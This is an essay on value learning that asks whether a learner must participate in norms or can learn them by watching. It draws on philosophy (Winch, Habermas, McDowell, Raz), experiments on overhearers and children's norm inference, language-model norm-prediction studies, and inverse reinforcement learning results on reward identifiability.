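Peter Winch, in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), thought that the austere observer would run into difficulty even earlier than Hart supposed. To find a regularity, you have to decide which events count as the same. Physicists decide this by the standards of physics. But the people a social scientist studies already sort their own actions by the rules they follow, so the social scientist has to grasp those rules before finding any regularities. Winch's example comes from the Gospel of Luke, where a Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other men and a tax collector asks for mercy. Whether both men were doing the same thing depends on what counts as prayer, which is a religious question.

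At the wedding, one guest raises a glass of champagne, another raises a glass of water, and a third raises a hand to wave to an aunt. A camera can record all this without sorting the actions into kinds. Anyone who knows about toasts will group the first two, but someone thinking about Ana's resolution will separate them and may group the champagne with the trifle.

Winch concluded that a social scientist understands people more as an engineer understands colleagues than as an engineer understands machines. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, illustrate his view with war, which becomes unintelligible if you describe only the physical fighting and not the ideas involved. Winch also remarked that knowing how probable each Chinese word is would not amount to understanding Chinese. That remark is less obviously correct now that language models, trained largely to predict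 words, answer questions in Chinese and predict many human judgements about norms.

Winch required social scientists to grasp the participants' concepts, but he allowed them to use technical terms that the participants have never heard. Economists may speak of liquidity preference, the wish to hold cash instead of less accessible assets, even if no shopkeeper does, as long as they explain the term through concepts that shopkeepers understand, such as money and cost. People usually learn such concepts through training, but Winch's argument doesn't rule out other ways.

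One of Winch's own examples shows that someone can take part in a practice without believing in it. His 1964 essay *Understanding a Primitive Society* discusses the Azande of central Africa, who put questions to an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them and did not believe in witchcraft, but he kept a supply of the poison and ran his household by the oracle's verdicts. He reported that this worked as well as any other way he knew of running a home. On Shapiro's undemanding definition, he came close to accepting the practice. He also watched and questioned his neighbours, so we cannot tell from his case how much he learned by using the oracle himself.

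Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds Winch's claims about understanding individuals persuasive but thinks none of his claims about whole societies is well established. A value learner mostly needs the claims about individuals. It can accept that the guests' own concepts determine what counts as a toast without accepting that social science can never discover anything about toasting that people who make toasts don't know.

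### Judging reasons

Suppose the waiter hears Ana say "it's only for the toast". On the theory that Habermas (1984) sets out in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, she is implicitly claiming three things: that there is going to be a toast, that drinking for a toast is all right, and that she means what she says. Her friend can challenge any of them, and Ana can answer with reasons. Habermas argues that this makes neutral interpretation impossible:

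1. To understand what people say, you have to know what reasons could support it.
2. To understand those reasons, you have to see why they are good or bad, or why it is too early to tell.
3. You can see that only by judging them, and you have to use your own standards to do so.
4. So you cannot understand what people say without taking a position on their reasons.

Habermas calls an interpreter who does this a *virtual participant*. The participation is virtual because the interpreter doesn't have to speak to anyone, and the position he takes can be a rejection. The waiter who thinks "that's a feeble excuse" has done everything the argument requires. He has judged Ana's reason without adopting her resolution, and Ana cannot hold him to anything.

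Thomas McCarthy, who translated the book into English, objected to the step from understanding reasons to judging them. He argued that we need our own sense of what makes a reason good in order to recognise a reason at all, but that we can recognise one without judging it. A juror on the first morning of a trial can follow both lawyers and have no opinion. Habermas can reply that withholding judgement is also a position, but this makes his conclusion much weaker, since an observer who understands Ana's excuse and has no view on it now counts as a participant. McCarthy accepts the more useful part of the argument, which is that someone with no sense of what would excuse a drink could not tell Ana's excuse from a remark about the weather. People learn that sense through training.

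Habermas does require actual discussion elsewhere, but for a different purpose. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), he holds that a norm of justice is valid only if everyone affected could accept its consequences as participants in a discussion. As McCarthy explains in the introduction, no theorist can settle this by imagining the discussion. The requirement would apply if the families were deciding whether the wedding should be dry. But Ana's resolution answers what Habermas treats as a separate kind of question, about who a person is and wants to be. So his requirement gives no direct reason to think a learner must argue with Ana to find out what she values.

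Towards the end of *Making It Explicit* (1994), which describes conversation as scorekeeping, Robert Brandom reaches a conclusion that sounds stronger. He argues that an outsider who interprets a whole community as exchanging reasons is then keeping score as an insider does, and is treating the members as some of "us". To say what the members are committed and entitled to, the outsider must state their commitments in his own words and work out what follows from them, relying only on his own understanding of what follows from what. Brandom draws his conclusion from the fact that the members do exactly this for one another.

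But "us" includes everyone who gives and asks for reasons, and most of them have never given up anything. If the waiter counts the trifle against Ana because sherry is alcohol, he commits himself to the claim that sherry is alcohol, but not to avoiding it. The scorekeeping can also be one-way, since he could keep Ana's score from behind the kitchen door without her knowing he exists. In a debate with Brandom in 2000, Habermas made the related complaint that Brandom's listener is like an audience member who works out what the speaker is committed to, whereas a person being spoken to owes the speaker an answer. Of the arguments so far, Brandom's comes closest to showing that an interpreter must be bound by something, but it shows only that he is bound by the ordinary use of his own words.

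### Going on to new cases

Ana's friends think it was brave of her to announce her resolution in front of her whole family. "Brave" and "cruel" seem both to describe an act and to evaluate it. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, and call concepts such as "good" and "wrong" *thin*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that philosophers have used thick concepts to question whether facts and values are distinct. These concepts also matter for value learning, because a learner that knows which acts people have called brave still has to work out which new acts they would call brave.

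John McDowell's 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* contains the most influential argument about this. His opponents are non-cognitivists, who hold that value judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. On one version of their view, "brave" combines a neutral description with approval. McDowell replies roughly as follows:

1. If the description can always be separated from the approval, an outsider could learn the description alone. The outsider could then predict which new acts a community would call brave without trying to understand what its members admire about them.
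2. But brave acts may have nothing in common that anyone could pick out without understanding that admiration. Running into a burning house can be brave, and so can turning back below a summit while the rest of the party calls you a coward.
3. An outsider who ignores the admiration would then have nothing to guide him in new cases.
4. So there is no reason to assume that the description can always be separated from the approval.

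McDowell explicitly says that the outsider need not *share* the community's admiration, only try to make sense of it. His argument therefore supports the claim that understanding a norm requires imagining the insider's viewpoint, but not that it requires being bound by the norm.

The second premise, which describes a property philosophers call *shapelessness*, is the one to worry about. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, works through McDowell's argument to clarify the view that thick concepts are irreducibly thick. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, replies that the argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists have to believe. Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, had already pointed out in a 1981 reply to McDowell that people may react alike to a range of things without being able to say what unites them, other than the reaction itself.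 For example, nobody can define what makes people laugh, but a comedian who is tired of his own jokes still knows which ones will get a laugh.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked the premise more directly in 2000. Children learn words like "brave" from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, mostly in agreement with everyone else. They argued that this agreement would be inexplicable unless the cases, described neutrally, shared a pattern, even one nobody can state. McDowell's defenders can answer that the children follow a similarity that only someone who sees the point of the concept can see. But the children's brains are responding to something in the examples, and a learner with enough examples might come to respond to it too, even if the pattern is too complicated to describe. The harder question, which only testing can settle, is whether a learner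 that picked up the pattern without understanding the concept's point would go wrong on cases unlike any it had met.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested another way to separate description from evaluation in 2009. A thick word may mean that something is good or bad because of *some* feature of a general kind, without specifying the feature. "Cruel" might mean "wrong because of the way it causes suffering", leaving open which ways are wrong. This keeps description and evaluation distinct, as non-cognitivists want, but you still have to follow the evaluation to know whether the next act is cruel. A philosopher can therefore reject McDowell's conclusion about facts and values and still accept his advice to interpreters, which covers most of what a value learner needs to know.

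Bernard Williams says in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an insightful observer can anticipate how people will use a value concept, and even join in their discussions of it, without holding their values. But the observer must grasp the concept's evaluative point in imagination, and cannot treat it as a strange way of dividing up neutral facts. Williams is often cited against McDowell for defending an observer who understands a value without sharing it, but the two agree on this question.

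Williams adds a distinction between understanding a word and being entitled to use it as one's own. He imagines a school where pupils call one building "Weeds" and only members of the school may properly use the name. Even an outsider who knows everything about the building and its name can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds" in his own voice. He can, however, report that a pupil said so and add that what the pupil said is true.

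### Advice from people who don't agree

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, saw that we often do more than report other people's norms. If you are dining with a vegetarian friend, you may say "you shouldn't eat that, there's meat stock in it" while eating a steak yourself. A lawyer can tell a client what the law requires of her while thinking the law is wicked. In Raz's best-known case, a Catholic expert in rabbinical law advises an orthodox Jew who knows less about it. Raz called these *detached statements*. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, describes them as informative normative statements that, unlike *committed* statements, do not express or convey acceptance of the hearer's point of view.

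These speakers correctly say what somebody ought to do according to a norm that they do not accept and that does not bind them. So a person can know what a norm requires without accepting it or being bound by it.

They are doing more than reporting what vegetarians or lawyers believe, which is all Hart's milder observer does. Suppose that no vegetarian at the table has noticed the stock in the soup. Nobody yet believes that this soup is forbidden, but you would still be right to say that your friend shouldn't have it. You have applied the norm yourself, as the waiter did with the trifle. Philosophers of law still disagree about how to analyse such statements, and some doubt that they form a distinct class. That dispute makes little difference to a value learner, which needs the right answer about the soup however such statements are analysed.

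McBride proposes a "wide-scope" analysis, in which the "ought" covers a whole conditional instead of only its second half. Roughly, your friend ought to make it the case that, *if* she holds to vegetarianism, she leaves the soup. She can comply by leaving the soup or by giving up vegetarianism. The analysis fits Ana's case well, because the waiter can remark on the sherry without presuming that she should keep her resolution, and she can reply that she dropped it last week.

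Raz's examples are evidence against the claim that an interpreter must be bound by a norm, but not against the claim that an interpreter must take part in either of the other two senses, because his speakers are so well prepared. The lawyer went to law school, and the Catholic presumably spent years with rabbinical texts and with people who argue about them. The vegetarian's friend has a fair idea why people avoid meat. A friend who knew only a list of forbidden foods couldn't work out whether meat grown from cells in a tank is forbidden, because that depends on whether the objection is to killing animals or to eating flesh.

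### What the waiter could know

In another version of the case, the waiter is as well informed as an outsider can be. He has known Ana's family for years, has worked at hundreds of weddings, and has heard every conversation in which the resolution came up. He still thinks the resolution is silly, and he has no standing to hold her to it.

He could know that Ana treats the resolution as a reason, if he has seen her refuse drinks when nobody was there to notice. Like her friends, he would be relying on assumptions about people that he could not get from her behaviour alone. He could know that she gave up drink because of her father's drinking, not the calories, so the sherry in the trifle will bother her more than the sugar. He could correctly tell her that, by her own standards, she should leave the trifle. He could also know that her cousin thinks toasts count, that her best friend thinks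 they don't, and that Ana has never considered the matter.

In that last case he could not know whether the resolution covers toasts. If the constitution claim is right that the question stays open until Ana answers it, nobody else could know either. He might predict her answer, but even if he correctly predicts on Friday that she will exempt toasts on Saturday, it doesn't follow that they were exempt on Friday.

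His detachment also keeps him from judging whether Ana is *right* to value sobriety so highly, because any answer would be a position of the kind Habermas describes. He can still learn what she values without answering, unless he thinks that what people really value is whatever they would value if they reasoned well. He would then need to know what good reasoning recommends, and he could not work that out without judging reasons himself.

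Part of what the waiter lacks is a power rather than knowledge. Hart distinguishes rules that impose duties from rules that give people the power to create, change or cancel duties, and he notes that promising depends on a simple rule of the second type. If Ana promised her sister that she would stay sober, her sister can release her from the promise. The waiter may foresee this before Ana does and know exactly what it will change, but he can't release her. To have that power, he would have to be someone Ana owes something to, which is closer to being an answerable participant than anything the arguments about understanding require.

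All the successful outsiders in this debate, including the waiter, were brought up somewhere and care about something. The waiter can imagine why sobriety matters to Ana partly because he has made promises to himself and broken them. McDowell and Williams require an interpreter to grasp the point of a value in imagination, but neither explains how much an interpreter must already care about to do this. Raz had no reason to ask, since his experts are all adult humans. Their arguments leave open whether a learner that had read about resolutions but never kept or broken one could see why the sherry matters.

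## Do participants learn more than onlookers?

In 1989 the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested whether people who overhear a conversation understand it as well as the people taking part. In two experiments, one person told another, the addressee, how to arrange twelve tangrams, which are silhouettes made of flat geometric pieces. Tangrams have no obvious names, so people have to decide what each one looks like, such as an ice skater. A third person, the overhearer, heard the whole conversation and tried to arrange the same figures. All three began as strangers, so the speaker and addressee shared no private knowledge. The addressees still placed the figures more accurately than the overhearers, although both had heard the same words.

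### Answers to other people's questions

People rarely describe an odd shape clearly enough on the first try. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how a listener who is unsure offers a phrase, such as "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?", and the speaker confirms it or adds something. They go on to the next object when the listener has understood. An overhearer who sees a chicken where the other two see a skater can't ask questions, and the other two go on whether or not he has understood.

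Schober and Clark gave some overhearers more time by letting them stop and restart a tape of the conversation as often as they liked, but *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) reports no apparent benefit. That makes sense if overhearers struggle because they need different words, since the tape only repeats the same ones.

An onlooker gets answers only to the questions other people ask. Suppose Ana tells a friend that she has stopped drinking, "apart from the obvious". If the friend asks "toasts?" and Ana nods, everyone nearby learns what the friend learns. But if the friend already knows what the exception is, she won't ask, and an onlooker who doesn't know won't find out, however clearly they hear the conversation.

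Joining a conversation late gets harder as the speakers shorten their descriptions. In one of Catchpole's experiments, speakers used about 30 words the first time they described a figure and about 12 the eighth time. Someone who has listened from the start at least knows how a figure came to be called "the skater".

Catchpole's own comparison of addressees and overhearers gives Schober and Clark only modest support. In 24 pairs of students, one student described twelve tangrams and the other picked them out of 24. Another 24 students then tried to pick out the figures from recordings. When the pairs could talk freely, addressees identified about 80 percent of the figures and overhearers 63 percent. When the addressee had to keep quiet, the scores were 71 and 59 percent, and that gap could easily be chance. This is roughly what you would expect if addressees do better because they can ask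 questions. But only eight pairs talked freely, and even there the addressees' advantage was borderline when Catchpole compared participants (p = 0.09). The overhearers also had other disadvantages. They worked alone at a computer, heard a mix of different speakers, and had no partner relying on them.

Onlookers may benefit from other people's questions too. Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that overhearers identified tangrams better after hearing a dialogue than after hearing a monologue. Catchpole replicated this twice, with scores of 64 percent for dialogue against 46 for monologue and then 66 against 51, but found no real difference in a third attempt, at 62 against 59. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* attributes the benefit to hearing more than one way of seeing the figure. Catchpole thinks it more plausible that the addressee's questions improve what the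 speaker says, which helps anyone listening. On either account, a value learner that can only listen should prefer hearing two friends argue about a resolution to hearing one person describe hers alone.

One advantage of taking part in a conversation is remembering more of it. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, put 60 students into groups of three. Two talked for five minutes while the third sat just as close and played chess against a computer, and then they swapped roles. After a 20-minute film about astrophysics, everyone wrote down all they could remember of the conversations. Overhearers recalled less than either speakers or addressees and were worse at saying who had said what. Because the overhearers were playing chess, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from being left out and how much from being distracted.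 The findings are more relevant to human eavesdroppers than to value learners, since a machine with a complete transcript does not have the same problem of forgetting.

In a tangram game, the speaker addresses the listener, who may ask questions, but nobody demands reasons or holds anyone to a promise. The experiments therefore support the evidence claim, that taking part yields evidence that watching does not, but they don't show that the learner has to be answerable.

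### Drawings that only two people understand

The tangram players already shared a language. In experiments published in 2007, Simon Garrod, Nicolas Fay and colleagues largely removed that shared starting point by having people play a game like Pictionary, in which they repeatedly conveyed the same set of ideas by drawing, without words. When a partner could respond, the drawings shrank over the rounds from detailed pictures to a few strokes. Repeating a drawing without any response did not have this effect. People who had not taken part had trouble understanding the simplified drawings.

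Players might first draw a museum as a building with pillars and a dinosaur, and end up drawing only two vertical lines. By then, most of the information is in their memory of how the drawing changed. Patrick Healey and colleagues, who had people draw pieces of music for each other, stressed that, unlike observers, players can also alter each other's drawings.

How badly an onlooker does depends on whom they watch. In 2008 Fay, Garrod and Leo Roberts compared drawings from isolated pairs with drawings from small communities, whose members kept changing partners. Outsiders understood the communities' drawings better, because these still looked more like what they stood for. People who use a sign with many partners can't rely so heavily on what they remember with one of them. If the same holds for norms, an onlooker should find it easier to learn how weddings work than what "the usual exception"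 means between Ana and her oldest friend.

People also learn something by watching. Fay, Bradley Walker, Nik Swoboda and Garrod reported in 2018 that people who could only observe another person's drawings still developed signs that became more effective and more widely shared from game to game, though those who could interact directly did best. This is awkward for a strong reading of the constitution claim, on which part of what a person values is settled in exchanges with others, because the players in these games do settle a drawing's meaning between them, yet onlookers can learn much of it.

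### Children at the next table

None of these games tests whether an onlooker can tell that people *ought* to do something. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) tested this with 64 three-year-olds in German daycare centres.

Each child saw an adult do something odd with unfamiliar objects, such as using a suction head to push a block across a styrofoam board until it fell into a gutter. The adult never said that this was the right way to do it. With half of the children, he made eye contact and used the child's name. For the others, he was a stranger at a separate table who never looked at them and talked only to himself. The researchers also varied whether he seemed to know the objects already or to be improvising. The child then had a turn, after which a puppet called Max got the block into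 the gutter by tilting the board.

Many of the children objected. Some said things like "No! It does not go like this!" and others handed Max the tool he had neglected. Children protested in about 2.5 of the 4 tasks on average when the adult had seemed to know what he was doing, and in 1.1 when he had seemed to be improvising. Whether the adult had addressed them made no difference. Of the 16 children who had only watched a confident stranger, 14 protested at least once, as did 15 of the 16 whom a confident adult had addressed by name.

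This is good evidence that children can pick up a norm without anyone teaching them, but it doesn't show that watching alone is enough. All the children handled the objects before Max did, and in the 20 trials where a child didn't copy the adult's action even partly, only one child protested. Perhaps doing an action yourself helps you see it as "how it's done", though the children who didn't copy it may simply have paid less attention.

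The other difficulty is that a three-year-old has already had years of being corrected. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, found the beginnings of norm enforcement in toddlers who had learned a simple game by playing it with an adult. The older children therefore came to the experiment with plenty of practice, so the experiment can't show how a learner with none would have understood the suction head. The competence claim, that only those who have learned to follow a norm can reliably recognise what it requires, can still hold if one kind of practice prepares a learner to recognise norms in general.

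Children who watch also infer norms that don't exist. About half of those who saw the adult improvising still corrected Max at least once. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) reports that three-year-olds inferred and enforced rules even when the adult had given no sign of one in words or behaviour, and calls them "promiscuous normativists". A child who corrects Max may learn from his reply, or from an adult's, that there was no rule, whereas a silent onlooker has to wait until someone else breaks the supposed rule and nobody objects.

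Research on vocabulary shows a similar difference between what children can learn by overhearing and what they do learn that way. In experiments that Nameera Akhtar and colleagues published in 2001, children aged two and a half learned new words for objects and actions as well by overhearing them as by being spoken to. But when Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald recorded a day of speech around each of 29 infants in Spanish-speaking families, only speech directed to the child was associated with a larger vocabulary at age two. The second study is small and correlational, but the two results are compatible. An experimenter who talks about a toy in full view makes the words easy to learn by overhearing, whereas adults at home mostly talk about things that an infant can't see or doesn't care about.

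### Readers who have never been to a wedding

Language models are the closest thing we have to a large-scale test of learning by watching. They are trained on a great deal of text about situations such as riding a bus or being embarrassed in church, but they have never been in those situations.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to get 555 situations, such as crying on a bus, flirting at a job interview or doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 of the situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four language models then estimated each situation's average rating.

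| Model | Average error (points) | Share of people further from the average than the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The models could answer in decimals, but people had to use whole numbers. Rounding the models' answers makes little difference, and GPT-4.5 still beats 553 of the 555 people.

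The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the models had to guess the average opinion while the people gave their own. Someone who knows that most Americans tolerate kissing at the movies, but can't stand it herself, will score badly. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is mainly a person's estimate of a shared standard, not her own taste. That is probably true of fighting in church and less true of chewing gum on a date. They suggest giving people the same guessing task as the models, which would settle the matter. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that the models predict the American average well, not that they understand norms better than nearly everyone.

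Models also do well on moral questions. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The scenarios came from earlier research, so some may have been in the model's training data. In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto gave four models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. He found that their preferences were broadly like people's but tended to be more uncompromising.

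### Reading in church

The models' mistakes on everyday norms are more informative than their scores. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Strimling and colleagues think people pictured someone reading a hymn or a prayer, while the model's answer was based on someone reading a novel. Every model also rated mumbling at the movies as much worse than people did. "Mumble" sounds like a criticism, but if you must speak during a film, it is considerate to mumble.

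These look like the errors of a learner who knows the words but has never been to a cinema. Strimling and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that such cases may reflect a limit on what anyone can learn from patterns in text. They point out that the models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between their errors. Some correlation is inevitable because the researchers measured every model against the same human averages, so a chance error in an average shows up in every model's error. But the averages are too precise for chance errors to explain much of the correlation.

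The models share much of their training text, though, so they could share mistakes for reasons unrelated to lacking a body. In its worst error, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. The three other models came within about a point of the human rating, although they had no experience of having a room either. GPT-5 even overestimated how acceptable it is to read in church. Newer models don't automatically do better, since GPT-5's average error was larger than that of the older GPT-4.5. But a mistake can't be a limit on learning from text if another text-trained model avoids it.

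McDowell's argument about brave acts raised the question of whether a learner who picks up a pattern without understanding its point would go wrong on unfamiliar cases. Strimling and colleagues' situations test this poorly because people have written about most of them for centuries. The ratings also all came from the United States, which is heavily represented in the text that models learn from. A better test would use a norm that a small group invented last month, with examples that the group's members find difficult.

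### What the models have read, and who corrected them

Strimling and colleagues credit the models' success to "statistical learning alone", and think this challenges theories that require lived experience. But the models learned from text full of people doing what McGeer and Brandom describe, such as accusing one another, making excuses, demanding reasons and withdrawing promises. One research collection, Scruples, contains 32,000 real anecdotes, many from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Hart's observer at the traffic light sees only that cars stop, whereas a model trained on such a forum also learns from people's complaints about those who broke a rule and from the excuses the rule-breakers gave.

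The models' scores show how much an onlooker can learn when other people have already asked the questions. They are very little evidence of how well it could learn norms from silent behaviour. If a society's members never explained themselves, its norms might be almost impossible to learn by reading or watching. But anyone who thinks a value learner must join in has to concede that other people can do the challenging and justifying.

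The scores are also consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns deciding which of people's actions express what they want and which are mistakes. A model can predict what people say about crying on a bus without making that decision, because what they say is part of their behaviour.

The models have also had some correction. In a common form of feedback training, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Feedback can keep influencing a learner after the people who gave it have gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a learner on a small grid whose caregiver rewarded it for reaching a green square. When the caregiver left, an ordinary learner soon stopped going there, but one that had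 built a model of the caregiver's rewards continued, even among obstacles it hadn't met in training. When that model was built from a twelfth of the data, the learner went round in loops and often missed the square, even though the reward its model predicted kept rising.

A chatbot that answers questions about etiquette may therefore be drawing on thousands of past corrections. This participation is limited and one-sided. People giving feedback can mark an answer down, but the model can't ask them why or remind them that they preferred the opposite yesterday.

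Nobody knows how much of the score on everyday norms depends on this training. We could find out by giving a model the same 555 situations before and after it. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model did about equally well on a set of exams before and after feedback training. This suggests that, if norms are like exam subjects, the models learned most of what they know about norms by reading. But feedback training is largely about what people find acceptable, so it may matter most for norms.

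### The average guest and Ana

Information about what people generally consider appropriate helps a value learner fill in the assumptions it can't get from behaviour. A model given Americans' views on toasts, resolutions and broken promises would probably describe Ana's glass of wine much as her friends do, without mentioning spoons.

It would still not know what Ana values. In Strimling and colleagues' data, every one of the 555 participants differed from the group's verdict by more than 0.68 points on average, which is why GPT-4.5 outperformed them all. A machine that knew the group's verdict perfectly and used it to guess what each participant thinks would therefore be wrong about every one of them by more than 0.68 points on average. The same result that makes the model look good at norms also means that the average is an imperfect guide to any individual. An average near the middle of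 the scale can even hide a split between people who mind kissing at the movies and people who don't, with nobody in between.

Models can do better if they have information about the individual. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with each of 1,052 Americans and had it answer a long social survey as each of them would. It matched their answers 85 percent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. When the model had only demographic details such as age, sex and politics, the figure was about 70 percent. The model did best by reading the transcripts, without talking to anyone, but the transcripts recorded each person's answers to somebody else's questions.

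A perfect forecast of Ana's survey answers would still leave out her commitments. She might rate drinking at a wedding 9 out of 9 because she doesn't object to other people doing it, but have promised her sister that she won't do it herself. Whether she is breaking her word depends on what she said, to whom, and whether anyone has released her. An onlooker who was in the room or has read her messages can know all of that. But if nobody has ever asked Ana whether toasts count, the onlooker has no answer to overhear or read.

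## Can a learner settle the question by choosing what to test?

A learner that can act doesn't have to wait for someone to ask Ana whether toasts count. It can send the waiter round with champagne just before the toast and again an hour later, and see whether she treats the two trays differently. More generally, it can create situations that separate the explanations it is still considering, while a passive observer sees those situations only if they happen to arise.

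Ana's behaviour was ambiguous in two ways. There is ambiguity about rewards, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour the best thing to do, even for somebody who never makes a mistake. There is also ambiguity about rationality, because the learner doesn't know how well Ana's behaviour serves her wants. Choosing the right tests can remove almost all the ambiguity about rewards, but on its own it doesn't remove the ambiguity about rationality.

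### Moving the walls

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone in a maze who always takes the shortest route to a square x. The person may want only x, or may also like a square y and pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the route. The learner can't find out which by watching longer in the same maze, but it can by moving the walls. If the person heads for y when x is 11 steps away and y is only 4, the learner can tell that they value y, and roughly how much.

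Amin and Singh set aside the harmless ambiguity about the scale of the rewards, and the case of a person who finds everything equally good and so might do anything. They prove that an experimenter who can build any environment, and who watches a perfectly rational person, can find out everything else:

1. Put the person in one of two places and let them stay or move to the other. Their choice shows which place is better. A single experiment can pair off all the places at once, so half of them drop out each round. With 100 places, seven rounds find the best and another seven find the worst.
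2. In each remaining place, offer a choice between staying put and a gamble, with probability α of landing in the worst place and 1 − α of landing in the best. If the person gambles, raise α; if they stay, lower it. Seven rounds of halving the range locate every place to within a hundredth of the distance between worst and best.

That makes about 21 experiments. In general, the number grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of places and ε is the error you will tolerate, so doubling the number of places adds only a couple of experiments.

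Amin and Singh don't think a real experimenter could rearrange the world this freely. In their simulations, the learner could only add or remove walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. At best, a learner that saw a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5 points. After 25 mazes, a learner that chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible had a largest error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 when the mazes were drawn at random.

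Watching someone in two environments is sometimes enough to settle the question. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who follows the noisy formula, choosing better options more often but not always. Suppose Ana keeps walking over to the bar. She may like being there, or she may be going to see her cousin, who is standing behind it. Behaviour in one environment doesn't separate what someone gets now from what they expect to get later. With n situations and k possible actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues show that these correspond to how good the future looks from each situation, and that for any choice of them there is a reward function that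 fits the behaviour.

If the cousin moves to the other end of the room, the learner can see whether Ana still goes to the bar. Observing a second environment gives the learner another n × (k − 1) numbers about the same wants. Cao and colleagues prove that the data from both environments determine the reward function up to an added constant, as long as the actions lead to sufficiently different places in the two environments. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

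### Opening doors

In *interactive* inverse reinforcement learning, the learner can experiment while working alongside the person, and its own actions change what the person does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses a grid of 49 cells with locked doors between them. The person steers a cart, and the learner can unlock two doors at a time, which then fall shut again. Three cells hold rewards of 1, 2 and 3 points, and only the person knows where they are. At the start of each round the learner commits to a plan for which doors it will open, which in effect gives the person a new maze. The person sees the plan and chooses a route.

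If the person heads north-east in the first maze, they may prefer the reward there, or there may be a better one in the west that they couldn't reach. So the learner opens a western route of the same length, and the person goes west. The learner can then lengthen that route one step at a time. In this game a reward loses a tenth of its value with every step of delay. If the doors let the person reach only one of the two rewards, 3 points in the west are worth more than 2 in the north-east when the western route is three steps longer, but less when it is four steps longer. The learner can therefore work out how the two rewards compare from the number of extra steps at which the person switches to the north-east.

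Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the person always responds optimally and the learner can create any environment, there is a single environment in which the person's response fits only the true reward function and rescaled versions of it. The learner doesn't know in advance which environment this is, because that depends on the reward function it is trying to find. But it can check any guess in one round by building the environment that would confirm the guess if it were right. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the power to create any environment a very strong assumption, and a learner that can only open doors doesn't have that power.

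In the practical method, the learner picks a reward function that fits everything seen so far, acts on the best plan for it, and discards any reward functions that the person's response contradicts. With an optimal partner, this learner soon lost much less reward per round than one that had seen only the response to a single plan. With a partner who followed the noisy formula, watching more trips through the same maze helped, but watching trips through new mazes helped much more. The partners were all simulated, and the results average only five runs for the optimal partner and ten for the noisy one. The partners were also trying only to collect rewards, not to inform the learner, so the learner was still experimenting rather than being addressed.

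The more recent *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can't build environments and has to choose from a fixed list. It tries them in turn until it has a rough estimate, then picks whichever would most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the rewards. The error then shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how long the list is. With 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first stage did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated person then wandered at random, which showed the learner that all the other squares were equally good. But if no environment on the list involves some part of the reward function, more demonstrations won't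 help the learner infer that part.

The learner and the person can also have different goals. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. In its simulation of a robot navigating around a human, a method that assumed shared goals scored −54. The paper's own method scored −21, close to the −20 the robot scored when both goals were known from the start. Here too, the simulated human acts to maximize their own reward.

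### What no test can show

All these results assume that the person is rational, or rational apart from noise of a known form. Villin and colleagues show that if this assumption is wrong, for instance because the person is noisier than the learner thinks, their guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best they could do. This is reassuring about drivers and robot operators. But if Ana really wants to be sober and accepts wine at nine weddings in ten, she falls far short, and the learner can't work out how far without already knowing what she wants.

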